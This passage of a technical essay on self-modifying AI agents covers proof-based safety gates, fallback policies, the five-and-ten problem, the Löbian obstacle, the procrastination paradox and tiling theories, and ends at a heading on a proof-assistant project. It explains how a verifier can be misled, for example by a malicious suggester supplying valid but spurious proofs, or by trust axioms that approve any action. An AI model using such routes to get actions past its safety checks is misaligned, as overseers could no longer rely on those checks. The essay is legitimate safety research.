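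This seems too strong as a claim about every action. If the suggester has a short, known running time, T can calculate what it will return without a general proof of consistency. If a rewrite keeps the same searcher, the unknown results of the search can cancel out, as they did in the earlier comparison of rewrites that keep or delete the searcher. But the argument does apply when the proof needs an upper limit on what an open-ended search might achieve. An agent that falls back on permanent inaction avoids this difficulty, because its fallback will never act on another proof.

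### How good should the fallback be?

The value of the fallback also determines how much risk the gate allows. Fallenstein and Soares do not work this out, but it follows from their scale, on which destroying everything has value 0 and the best possible outcome has value 1. Let b be the value of doing nothing. An action with probability p of destroying everything is worth at most 1 − p. It can pass only if 1 − p is at least b, so p can be at most 1 − b.

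| Value of doing nothing | Highest risk of destruction that can pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

When b is 0, every action provably passes, trivially, because no utility is below 0. When b is 0.01, an action with a 99 per cent risk of destruction can pass if the remaining 1 per cent leads to the best possible outcome. Even if inaction is safe, the agent is "almost certainly not destructive" only if its utility function already puts inaction close to the top of the scale.

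A baseline that high also blocks almost everything else. If doing nothing is worth 0.98, an action worth 0.97 is rejected, however much good it does along the way. Even an action worth 0.99 may be rejected, because the proof has to distinguish two values only 0.01 apart.

Suppose the theory can establish each value only to within 0.03 in either direction, and the uncertainties are unrelated. When doing nothing is worth 0.01, the best upper bound the theory can prove for it is 0.04. An action then needs a true value of at least 0.07 to pass, which a useful action can easily reach. When doing nothing is worth 0.98, the theory cannot rule out that it is worth 1, the maximum. The theory can prove only that a perfect action is worth at least 0.97, so no action passes.

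A designer can avoid some of this by choosing a better fallback than inaction, such as a simple controller with a long record of working well. This raises the minimum, and the agent does something useful even if no proposal ever passes. But the controller runs unchecked, so any mistakes in it directly affect the agent's behaviour. And the more complicated the controller is, the harder it is to prove anything about its value.

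### When doing nothing does harm

A fallback policy can give a different default for each observation, and sometimes the default should be to act. Suppose a program is driving a car towards an obstacle. Doing nothing means hitting the obstacle and is worth 0.05, driving onto the pavement is worth 0.1, and braking is worth 0.95. If the fallback is to do nothing, the program is allowed to drive onto the pavement, because 0.1 is better than 0.05. Making braking the fallback rules this out.

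Fallenstein and Soares use an active fallback in one example. The agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, and its fallback is to press the button immediately, so the agent needs a proof to leave the button alone.

"Do nothing" is also ambiguous for most machines. A drone that receives no new commands might hover, continue in a straight line or fall, depending on how its motors are designed to respond. Orseau and Ring point out that an agent that is part of its environment affects that environment whenever it computes, so even a program that sends no commands has effects. It uses power and takes time, and someone may be able to read its memory. Fallenstein and Soares avoid the question in their model by treating inaction as one more action on a finite list, with its consequences already included in EU, so whoever defines EU has to specify those consequences.

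Other people may also react to what the agent would do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmail problem in which a researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict its behaviour. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only if the program is certain to pay.

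This case reveals a gap in the suggester-verifier agent's guarantee, one that Fallenstein and Soares do not discuss. Suppose the fallback is to do nothing. Once the virus is out, doing nothing costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million, so the verifier accepts "pay". The researcher reads this in the code and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million even though its verifier is sound. An agent with only the fallback policy would never pay, so the researcher would not release the virus and the agent would lose nothing.

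The one-step guarantee still holds, in that after every observation the agent does at least as well as the fallback would from there. But it may do worse than the fallback overall, because its policy affects which observations it gets. This can happen even if the predictions are imperfect, since a researcher who is usually right can still decide that the blackmail is worth trying.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* recommends policy selection, which means choosing a whole policy before looking at the observation. A gate could do the same by comparing whole policies. "Pay if the virus is released" would then be worth −$100 million and "never pay" would be worth 0, so the gate would reject the change. The proof would be harder because it would have to cover every observation the agent might make and how other people respond to its code.

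### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that compares a proposal with its fallback acts on only one of them. It never finds out what the other would have brought, so it has to work out that action's value by reasoning. This is difficult for an agent that can read its own code, because it may be able to prove in advance which action it will take.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about how much money it gets. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10 by default.

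If the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, even though nothing about the world makes the 5 better than the 10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent finds a proof that ranks the 5 above the 10, so it takes the 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the 10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
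4. So if P is provable, P is true. The theory can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, because it can reason about the agent's code. It therefore proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that the 10 would bring nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the 5.

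A sound theory does not help, because P is true. The agent takes the 5 and gets 5, and the statement about the 10 is true only because its condition never holds. The mistake is using "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" to measure what the 10 is worth.

The same logic can make an action look too good. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a program that always outputs "Low", where outputting "High" would be worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. The theory proves that the program never outputs "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the result is worth 3. A method that looks for proofs of this kind may then select "Med" as the best output.

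Several obvious repairs fail. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that checks short proofs first and acts on the first complete comparison it finds. This agent takes the $10 in the simple case, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone makes the world harder to predict without changing what it pays, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does. Making the agent uncertain about its situation does not remove the problem either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

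Probabilities have a similar difficulty. An agent usually calculates the probability of a result given an action by dividing the probability that both happen by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, this is 0/0. A small chance of a hardware fault makes the fraction defined, but its value may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do badly, so it always goes left, for a reason unrelated to the path on the right.

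### Can a spurious proof discredit the fallback?

The five-and-ten agent has nearly the same structure as the suggester-verifier agent. Its default is the better option, and it leaves that default only when it has a proof. So a proof that made the fallback look terrible could in principle lead the verifier to accept a bad action.

If T is sound, this cannot happen in Fallenstein and Soares's model as stated. Their EU is a function of an observation and an action, so EU(o, fb(o)) has a definite value whether or not the agent takes the fallback action. If that value is 0.9, a sound T cannot prove that it is at most 0.1.

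However, the model starts with EU already defined. For an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, someone has to write that definition, and an easy choice, "if the agent does a, the utility is x", removes the protection. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.9 and a is worth 0.1. The suggester searches for a proof of "if the agent does a, it gets 0.1, and if it does fb(o), it gets 0", which the verifier accepts as evidence for a. If the proof exists, the suggester returns it, the agent does a and gets 0.1, and the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, as long as the theory can verify that the suggester's search would find it. The agent therefore gets 0.1 instead of 0.9, even though the proof is valid and the theory is sound.

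This adapts the five-and-ten argument, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a very similar arrangement. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a proposal that combines policy selection with reasoning about the agent's choice as the output of an algorithm.) In that example, an agent receives a proof and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it decides by its own means. A malicious proof searcher defeats the agent by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

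An untrusted suggester is therefore more dangerous under this definition than under Fallenstein and Soares's. Their design allows a malicious suggester because the verifier rejects invalid proofs, but a spurious proof is valid, so the verifier accepts it.

One repair is known as the chicken rule. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If the theory is consistent and can prove what the agent's code does, it contains no such proof, because the agent would respond by taking the action. The rule also blocks the argument from Löb's theorem, because the theory cannot prove that the first search will find nothing, and so can no longer prove that the agent would act on a proof of P.

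*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports the same kind of failure in agents that use probabilities, and treats epsilon-exploration as the corresponding fix. An agent using this method takes every available action with some small probability, so it gets real evidence about actions it would normally avoid.

Neither repair suits an agent whose main purpose is to avoid destruction. Under the chicken rule, the agent takes a destructive action if it proves that it never will. This never happens if the theory is consistent, but if the theory is inconsistent, the rule can trigger the action the fallback was meant to prevent. Epsilon-exploration is worse, because it requires the agent to try destructive actions occasionally. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so at each decision, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one such action within a thousand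 decisions.

### Changing one bit instead

The Gödel machine avoids the five-and-ten problem differently. The two sides of Schmidhuber's target theorem differ only in the value they assign to switchbit at t₁, and each side uses that value in place of the true one.

Suppose switching leads to the $5 and not switching leads to the $10. The machine may be able to prove that switchbit will be 1 at t₁. Under the "if" definition, it could then prove anything about what happens if the bit is 0. With substitution, it changes the bit to 0 in the state and works out from the hardware axioms that a machine in that state would collect $10. The comparison is then between $5 and $10, and a sound theory cannot prove that 5 is greater than 10.

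*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes a similar fix for the original problem. The agent considers copies of itself, each altered to take a particular action as soon as the decision comes up. It chooses an action if it can prove that the corresponding copy has the highest expected utility. Each copy does take its action, so no conditional statement about that action is true merely because its condition is false.

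Substitution depends on changing the right thing, but Schmidhuber does not say that check() reads the bit again after waiting for t₁ to pass and before handing control to switchprog. If it does not, a machine whose bit is changed to 0 during the wait will run switchprog anyway. The two sides of the target theorem would then be equal, so the strict version would reject every rewrite and the relaxed version could accept any of them. For the comparison he intends, the machine must test the bit after the wait and go back to searching if it is 0. This test is easy to add, but the alternative has to be part of the machine's actual code.

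A more serious limit is that changing one machine's bit leaves every other machine unchanged. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes this criticism of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by changing it and holding fixed everything it does not cause. The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an agent. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

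In the same example, the switching rule can leave both machines worse off. Suppose two identical Gödel machines are about to play, both currently cooperating, and each finds a rewrite that defects. In its comparison, each machine changes its own bit and holds the other machine's behavior fixed. Switching earns $3 instead of $2 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. Switching is $1 better in either case, so the target theorem is true and easy to prove. Both machines switch, and each gets $1 instead of the $2 it would have had if neither had switched.

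The "if" definition can do better here, because a proof can use the fact that identical programs give identical outputs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows this with a version of the blackmail problem in which the researcher predicts the agent from its original source code. The method goes through the outcomes from best to worst (losing nothing, losing $100 million, losing $150 million) and looks for a policy that provably leads to each one. Since the researcher's prediction comes from the same code, the theory can prove that the agent loses nothing if its policy is to refuse, so the method chooses to refuse.

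Substitution blocks the spurious proofs that the "if" definition allows, but it ignores copies of the agent, whereas the "if" definition can take copies and predictors into account. Updateless decision theory is meant to have both advantages by evaluating what would follow if the agent's algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reports that nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of this. Such a definition would have to specify how changing one algorithm's output affects all the others that resemble or predict it, although the change itself is logically impossible.

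We also cannot rely on an agent to repair its own method of comparison, because it uses that method to judge the repair. Before it is copied, an agent that follows causal decision theory approves a rewrite that makes it cooperate with its copy, since the copy will inherit the change, but it rejects the same rewrite afterward. In the blackmail case, it believes it can no longer affect a prediction made from its original code. If it expects to be blackmailed whatever it does, it concludes that a rewrite committing it to refuse would lose it $50 million, because refusing loses $150 million and paying loses $100 million. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calculates that such an agent could be willing to pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

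## Approving a successor: the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox

The suggester-verifier agent's guarantee depends on its theory T being sound, but the agent ordinarily does not have to prove that T is sound. It does have to when an action would create a successor of the same design, because the action's value then depends on which proofs the successor will accept.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised this problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft paper, introduces "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an agent acts only after proving that the action serves a fixed goal. Fallenstein and Soares study the same problem for agents that compare each action with a fallback.

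A parent that could predict everything its successor will do would have little difficulty approving it, but little use for it. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* considers future versions far more intelligent than the current reasoner. The parent can then read its successor's code and learn the rules it follows without knowing which actions those rules will produce.

### What the parent has to prove

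The parent has observed o and is considering an action a that would turn it into the successor. The successor will then observe o′ with probability P′(o′) and respond with the action next(o′). It has its own fallback policy fb′, and EU′ gives the value of its actions. With probability P′(∗), the boundary between the agent and its surroundings breaks down, and the model of observing and then acting no longer applies. That outcome has the value EU′(∗).

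Fallenstein and Soares build their argument from seven numbered statements. T is the parent's theory, and T′ is the theory in which the successor checks proofs.

1. **Value of the rewrite.** T proves that EU(o, a) = P′(∗) × EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, next(o′)).
2. **A good enough new fallback.** T proves that P′(∗) × EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, fb′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)). Creating the successor would be no worse than the parent's default action even if the successor only ever used its fallback.
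3. **The missing step.** The parent still needs T to prove that EU′(o′, next(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′)) for every o′, which means that the successor never does worse than its own fallback.
4. **The trust condition.** For every property φ of whole numbers, T proves that whenever T′ proves φ(n), φ(n) is true.
5. **Trust in target theorems.** Observations and actions are finite in number, so a designer can number them and apply the trust condition to them. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then it is.
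6. **Inspection of the code.** T proves that, after every o′, either T′ proves that next(o′) is at least as good as fb′(o′), or next(o′) is fb′(o′).
7. **Conclusion.** The successor's action is therefore at least as good as its fallback in every case, which supplies the missing step. Together with the first two statements, this gives the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)).

Suppose a breakdown has probability 0.1 and value 0.2. The successor makes one observation with probability 0.6, after which its fallback is worth 0.5, and another with probability 0.3, after which its fallback is worth 0.4. If it always falls back, creating it has an expected value of 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.44. The parent's own default is worth 0.40, so the new fallback is good enough.

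The successor might find an action worth 0.9 after the first observation, which would raise the total to 0.68. The parent doesn't need to know about that action, but it must rule out the successor taking an action worth 0.1 instead, which would make the total only 0.20. The trust condition lets the parent rule this out without predicting the successor's choice.

### Where the proof fails

The obvious plan, in which the successor keeps the parent's theory (T′ = T), satisfies the trust condition only if T is inconsistent. The condition applies to every statement, including "0 = 1", for which it amounts to a proof in T that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T can prove this only if it is inconsistent.

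By Löb's theorem, if the trust condition holds for a property, T proves that every number has the property. T would therefore prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so a verifier that used T could approve anything.

If both agents use ZFC instead, the trust condition is missing. The parent can prove that its successor acts only on valid ZFC proofs, but it cannot infer "this comparison is true" from "ZFC proves this comparison", so it takes its default action. This failed inference is the Löbian obstacle, and it applies even if the rewrite only tidies the code. It also applies if the rewrite changes nothing, because in this model leaving the code alone also creates a successor.

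Giving the successor a stronger theory does not help. A stronger theory proves everything that T proves, so a parent that could prove the stronger theory sound could also prove T sound.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent using ZFC cannot rewrite itself. Taken literally, this is too strong for their model, which has finitely many possible observations and a suggester that always returns an answer. The parent could run the successor's suggester on every possible observation. Whenever the suggester returned a valid proof, the parent could copy it to establish the comparison directly. Otherwise, the parent would know that the successor falls back. Neither case requires a general proof that ZFC is sound.

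This method usually takes too much computation to be practical. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give about a million possible observations. If the successor thinks for a day about each, the parent has to simulate almost 2,900 years of the successor's thinking before creating it. The method also fails if the successor is an exact copy that will face the same choice, since the simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end. The obstacle rules out approval based on the successor's rules alone.

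Relaxing the criterion so that an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable does not work. The second condition is meant to allow a chain of proofs that eventually establishes safety. But from this definition, T proves that if T proves an action acceptable, the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable, including unsafe ones.

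### Why a Gödel machine fares no better

A Gödel machine has trouble with both sides of its target theorem, the first of which is the value of the rewrite. If the rewrite is another Gödel machine with the same theory, the existing verifier cannot prove that this theory is consistent, so it cannot use the general argument that the new machine will make good decisions. Fallenstein and Soares consider allowing rewrites only into machines with weaker theories, but they think this is undesirable.

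The second side is the value of staying put. As the previous section explained, the machine cannot rule out that T is inconsistent and that its searcher will happen to propose the best possible policy with a valid proof, so it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying put.

Suppose the current code earns 0.5 and the machine can prove that a rewrite earns at least 0.8. The machine still cannot prove that the rewrite is better, because staying put is worth 1 in the lucky case and T has no proof that this case won't occur. T also gives no probability for the lucky case that the machine could weigh against the gain. The machine therefore refuses 0.8, even though an inconsistent theory would be at least as likely to lead it into a disastrous rewrite.

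The weak criterion overcomes this problem only if the machine can prove that no policy could do better than the rewrite. One example is Schmidhuber's lever, which yields the maximum reward at every press. The argument also doesn't apply when the search is short enough to calculate in full, or when the rewrite keeps the same searcher, so that the searcher's unknown results cancel out.

### The button that the agent never presses

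Adding the trust condition to T as an axiom to get around the Löbian obstacle can go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an example that needs no knowledge of logic. An agent wants to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It can press now, which is its fallback, or wait and face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

Pressing is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice turns out to be worth. The agent reasons as follows:

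1. Suppose it waits now and presses at the next step. Then waiting now was worth 1, the same as pressing.
2. Suppose it waits again at the next step. It will do that only if it has a proof that waiting is no worse than pressing. By the trust condition, what it has proved is true.
3. In both cases, waiting now is no worse than pressing now, so the agent waits.

The next step is identical, so the agent waits again, and it never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Every decision follows the rule, but each relies on the next, so the agent ends with nothing, although its fallback would have secured the full value at once.

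An agent that uses ZFC without the trust condition cannot complete this reasoning, so it takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

For an agent that is going to press at the next step, waiting once would be harmless. But if its suggester could find a proof of this, the agent would wait at every step, and the proved statement would be false. A sound theory therefore cannot contain a proof that the suggester would find, so the missing proof is not an oversight in ZFC. The statement stays true only because the agent has no usable proof of it.

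### Whether a strict criterion helps

The informal argument shows only that the agent will press the button at some point whether or not it waits now, so waiting is as good as pressing but no better. An agent using the strict criterion would therefore press, because it accepts waiting only if waiting is strictly better.

But the trust condition also applies to strict comparisons. By Löb's theorem, a theory that has the condition for itself proves that waiting is strictly better than pressing, even though pressing has the highest value on the scale. Such a theory is inconsistent and proves every other target theorem too. Whether the agent presses the button then depends on whether its suggester finds one of these proofs.

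The strict criterion also fails to block the informal argument if later presses are worth more. Suppose pressing is worth 0.5 at the first step, 0.75 at the second, 0.875 at the third, and so on, approaching 1. At the first step, the agent reasons that at the second it will either press, which is better than pressing now, or wait because it has proved that waiting is better still. Waiting is strictly better in both cases, so the agent waits, and by the same reasoning at every later step it waits forever. There is no best moment to press in this example, but pressing at any moment is better than never pressing.

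### Theories that run out

The trust condition is consistent if the successor's theory is weaker than the parent's. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest version, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set that ZFC cannot prove to exist.

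An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves that T₆'s theorems are true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can no longer justify a successor in this way.

This version also avoids the procrastination paradox. The agent with T₇ may wait because it trusts the agent with T₆, and the waiting can continue down to T₀. The agent with T₀ cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button after at most seven delays. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a commenter says more generally that the agent will eventually press the button if the chain of successors must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in such a limit.

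A designer could start at a much higher level than seven. A machine that creates one successor a second for 100 years needs about 3.2 billion levels, and T with the index 3.2 billion is no harder to write down than T₇. The assumption about the inaccessible cardinal also applies to this theory. The finite supply of levels is therefore less of a problem for a machine with a known lifetime than it seems when starting from T₇.

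Still, Fallenstein and Soares don't find the scheme satisfactory. The agent uses up a level even when it keeps the same code. Each successor's theory is also weaker than its parent's. For example, T₁ proves that ZFC is consistent and T₀ does not. The starting index could be an infinite ordinal, which extends the counting past the whole numbers, but the limit would remain because any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

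### An endless sequence

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. These theories are consistent, but they prove falsehoods, including that standard set theory contains a contradiction. A gate that used them could approve an endless search for that contradiction, as in the earlier example of a program rewarded for finding a contradiction in arithmetic.

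This defect turned out to be unavoidable. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano Arithmetic (PA) and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each theory therefore proves some statements that are false of the ordinary whole numbers.

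The button example shows why. In an endless sequence of agents, each uses the next theory in the series. An agent presses the button unless it can prove in its theory that a later agent will press it.

1. The first agent's theory proves that the second agent will press unless the second theory proves that a later agent will.
2. The first theory also proves that the second theory is sound. So it proves that some later agent presses in either case.
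3. The first agent therefore doesn't press. The same reasoning applies to every other agent, so none of them presses.

Every theory in the series then proves the false statement that some later agent presses the button. In a nonstandard model, the press happens at one of the extra "numbers", a step that no agent in the row reaches.

An endless sequence of sound theories is still possible if each theory proves less about the next. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that came out of work with Christiano. Every formal proof has a code number, so one can define:

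Tₙ = PA + "if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

For any particular n, PA can decide whether n is such a code number. If ZFC is consistent, no n is, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove this for all n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent. This gap is essential because, if PA could prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, a version of Löb's argument would show that T₀ is inconsistent.

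If ZFC contained a contradiction, some proof of it would have the smallest code number, N. The extra axiom of T_N would then add nothing, so T_N would be plain PA. The theory before it would be PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to T₀. The sequence would be an ordinary countdown of N steps. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such N and the countdown never ends.

Fallenstein uses the same fact to prove that the sequence is consistent:

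- ZFC can prove that every theory in such a countdown is consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
- Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could confirm this by checking the contradictory proof, and would then be able to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.
- So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories follow, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that it is and that it isn't.

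The theories are also sound, because the only axiom each adds to PA is true.

### What the endless sequence can approve

A proof of consistency lets the parent trust a limited class of statements, called Π₁. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one a computer can carry out. An example is "the program does not destroy the world at any time t", if a computer could work out the state of the world at any given time.

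Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves a false statement of this kind. Then some number fails the test. Carrying out the test on that number gives a proof in PA that it fails, so Tₙ₊₁ proves both the statement and its negation. But Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ also proves that the Π₁ statements provable in Tₙ₊₁ are true.

"The agent will press the button at some time" is not a Π₁ statement. However long the agent has waited, it might still press the button later, so no finite record can refute the claim. The parent doesn't trust such a claim just because its successor has proved it, so the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox fails.

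The restriction suits a goal of avoiding destruction better than a goal of eventually doing something good. The sequence also loses some mathematics at each step, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. Fallenstein shows that the loss is limited as measured by the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, a common measure of strength. The ordinal never rises along the sequence and cannot fall forever, so it eventually stays constant. Fallenstein conjectures that it is the same for all the theories, but had not checked this.

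### Discounting the future

The usual target theorem compares two expected utilities, and such a comparison need not be a Π₁ statement. Fallenstein and Soares make it one by discounting. They split an action's value into rewards between 0 and 1 for each future step t, and multiply each reward by a weight γₜ. The weights add up to a finite total. The new target theorem is:

Σ γₜ × EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ × EU(o, fb(o), t)

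If this inequality is false, a finite calculation can show it. The calculation adds up the rewards from a for some number of steps, then adds the maximum reward for every later step. If that total is below what the fallback has earned by some step, a is worse. The target theorem is equivalent to the statement that no such counterexample exists. This statement is Π₁ if the rewards, the weights and the total weight are all computable fractions.

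Suppose the rewards at successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. A proposed action earns 0.4 at every step, and the fallback earns 0.5. After three steps, the fallback has a weighted total of 0.4375, but the proposal could still reach 0.475 if it earned the maximum reward of 1 from then on, so either could turn out better. After four steps, the fallback has about 0.469 and the proposal can reach at most 0.4375, so four steps are enough to show that the fallback is better, even though both sums have infinitely many terms.

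Fallenstein and Soares state, without giving the full proof, that agents using Fallenstein's sequence can then justify successors by nearly the same argument as before. An agent using Tₙ can conclude that a comparison is true if its successor proves it in Tₙ₊₁, and the number of rewrites is unlimited.

Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press the button. If each delay reduces the value by 1 per cent, pressing at the next step is worth 0.99, and pressing later is worth less. But the same discount makes the distant future almost irrelevant. At 1 per cent a year, a harm 1,000 years away counts for about 0.004 per cent of the same harm today, so a gate may accept a rewrite that brings small gains now and a disaster in 1,000 years.

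In a discussion under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant thinks a proof of optimality is probably possible with a discounted utility function, but asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies could be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. If someone answers no for every t, discounting cannot represent their goal.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

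Agents that assign probabilities instead of looking for proofs may still face the procrastination paradox. Christiano and colleagues proposed a probabilistic logic in 2013, partly to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler example. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent in an endless row must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press is below 1. If that probability is 1, the agent may press or not.

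Suppose the probability that a given agent or a later one presses the button is below 1. Then the probability that a later agent presses it is also below 1, so the given agent must press. But that makes the first probability 1, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore always assign probability 1 to an eventual press. Since no particular agent is required to press, the oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to a press that never happens.

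It is unclear how much this matters. One participant in the discussion asks why the paradox is a problem and tentatively suggests that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it immediately, so a formal theory that doesn't yield this conclusion fails to capture human reasoning. The participant still finds the paradox hard to take seriously, since so many ways of reasoning fail when time is infinite. That doubt is reasonable for the informal argument, which fails if there is a known deadline because the agent can't put off the last step. But a theory with the trust condition for itself is inconsistent, so even with a deadline it can prove at the last step that waiting is fine.

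More recent work has moved towards agents that maximise expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but note that he did not show that such agents tile. They sketch basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. A positive result is needed because avoiding Löb's theorem does not by itself make an agent's trust in its successors well placed, as the reflective oracle shows.

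*Tiling Without Omniscience* examines what happens to the 2025 argument if the agent's knowledge of which action its future self will rank highest is slightly wrong. An error of size ε adds at most ε to the final result, so the agent might prefer to modify itself, but by a margin of at most ε. For the agent to tile, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the self-modifications it might consider. The notes do not show that this will happen.

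An agent's design may also avoid part of the problem. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader suggests research on systems with a "fixed meta level", in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays the same while the rest becomes very powerful. For a proof-based agent, this could mean a verifier that no rewrite can change, so the agent would never have to approve a new one. But if the value of a rewrite depends on what that verifier will accept later, the agent must still infer "the comparison will be true" from "the verifier will have a proof", and keeping the verifier fixed does not justify that inference.

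A gate can avoid the inference by scoring each program without counting later rewrites, as long as the program's own behaviour doesn't depend on proofs in the same theory. But it then loses the main advantage of Schmidhuber's baseline, which is that it takes future discoveries into account.

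## Building the check in a proof assistant

The solutions to the Löbian obstacle described so far are arguments on paper, where it is easy to miss a detail that a working program would need. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only after checking every step in a formal language. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, proposed using one to build a toy model of agents that reason about modifying themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, recommended $36,750 for the work. The partial solutions were hard to try in existing proof software because it had too little support for self-reference, and Kumar hoped to encourage others to improve the software.

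In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported on the project's progress. They wanted to learn whether all the details could be made to work and how hard that would be.

### A robot with a default and a suggester

The agent runs in Botworld, a simulated grid that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Robots on the grid can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The task was to construct a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that some particular robot survives.

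Botworld suits this purpose because its designers write its laws, so the axioms about the environment can be exactly true. This means the robot can't repeat the mistake of the pumping machine, which relied on a false assumption about its well.

The robot uses the suggester-verifier design. Each time it acts, it runs its default program to get a default command, then gives the suggester that command and its observation. The verifier checks both the proof and the form of the theorem. The theorem must compare the default with the suggested alternative given this observation, so a valid proof of an unrelated theorem, such as 2 + 2 = 4, is rejected. The robot installs the suggested command if the verifier accepts it and the default command otherwise.

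The theorem compares the commands using a world state with a hole in it, which specifies the grid except for this robot's action. Filling the hole with the default command gives one complete state, and filling it with the alternative gives another. Botworld's rules determine what follows from each, and the utility function scores the results.

Suppose the utility is 1 if a certain robot still exists after ten steps and 0 otherwise. The default is to stay put, and the alternative is to dismantle whatever is in the next cell. If that robot is in the cell, staying put scores 1 and dismantling scores 0. If the agent can't see into the cell, the theorem has to cover every state that fits what the agent observes.

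The hole works like the substituted bit in the Gödel machine's target theorem. It rules out the spurious proofs that arise in the five-and-ten problem, but filling one robot's hole doesn't change the actions of any identical robots on the grid.

### From "HOL proves it" to "it is true"

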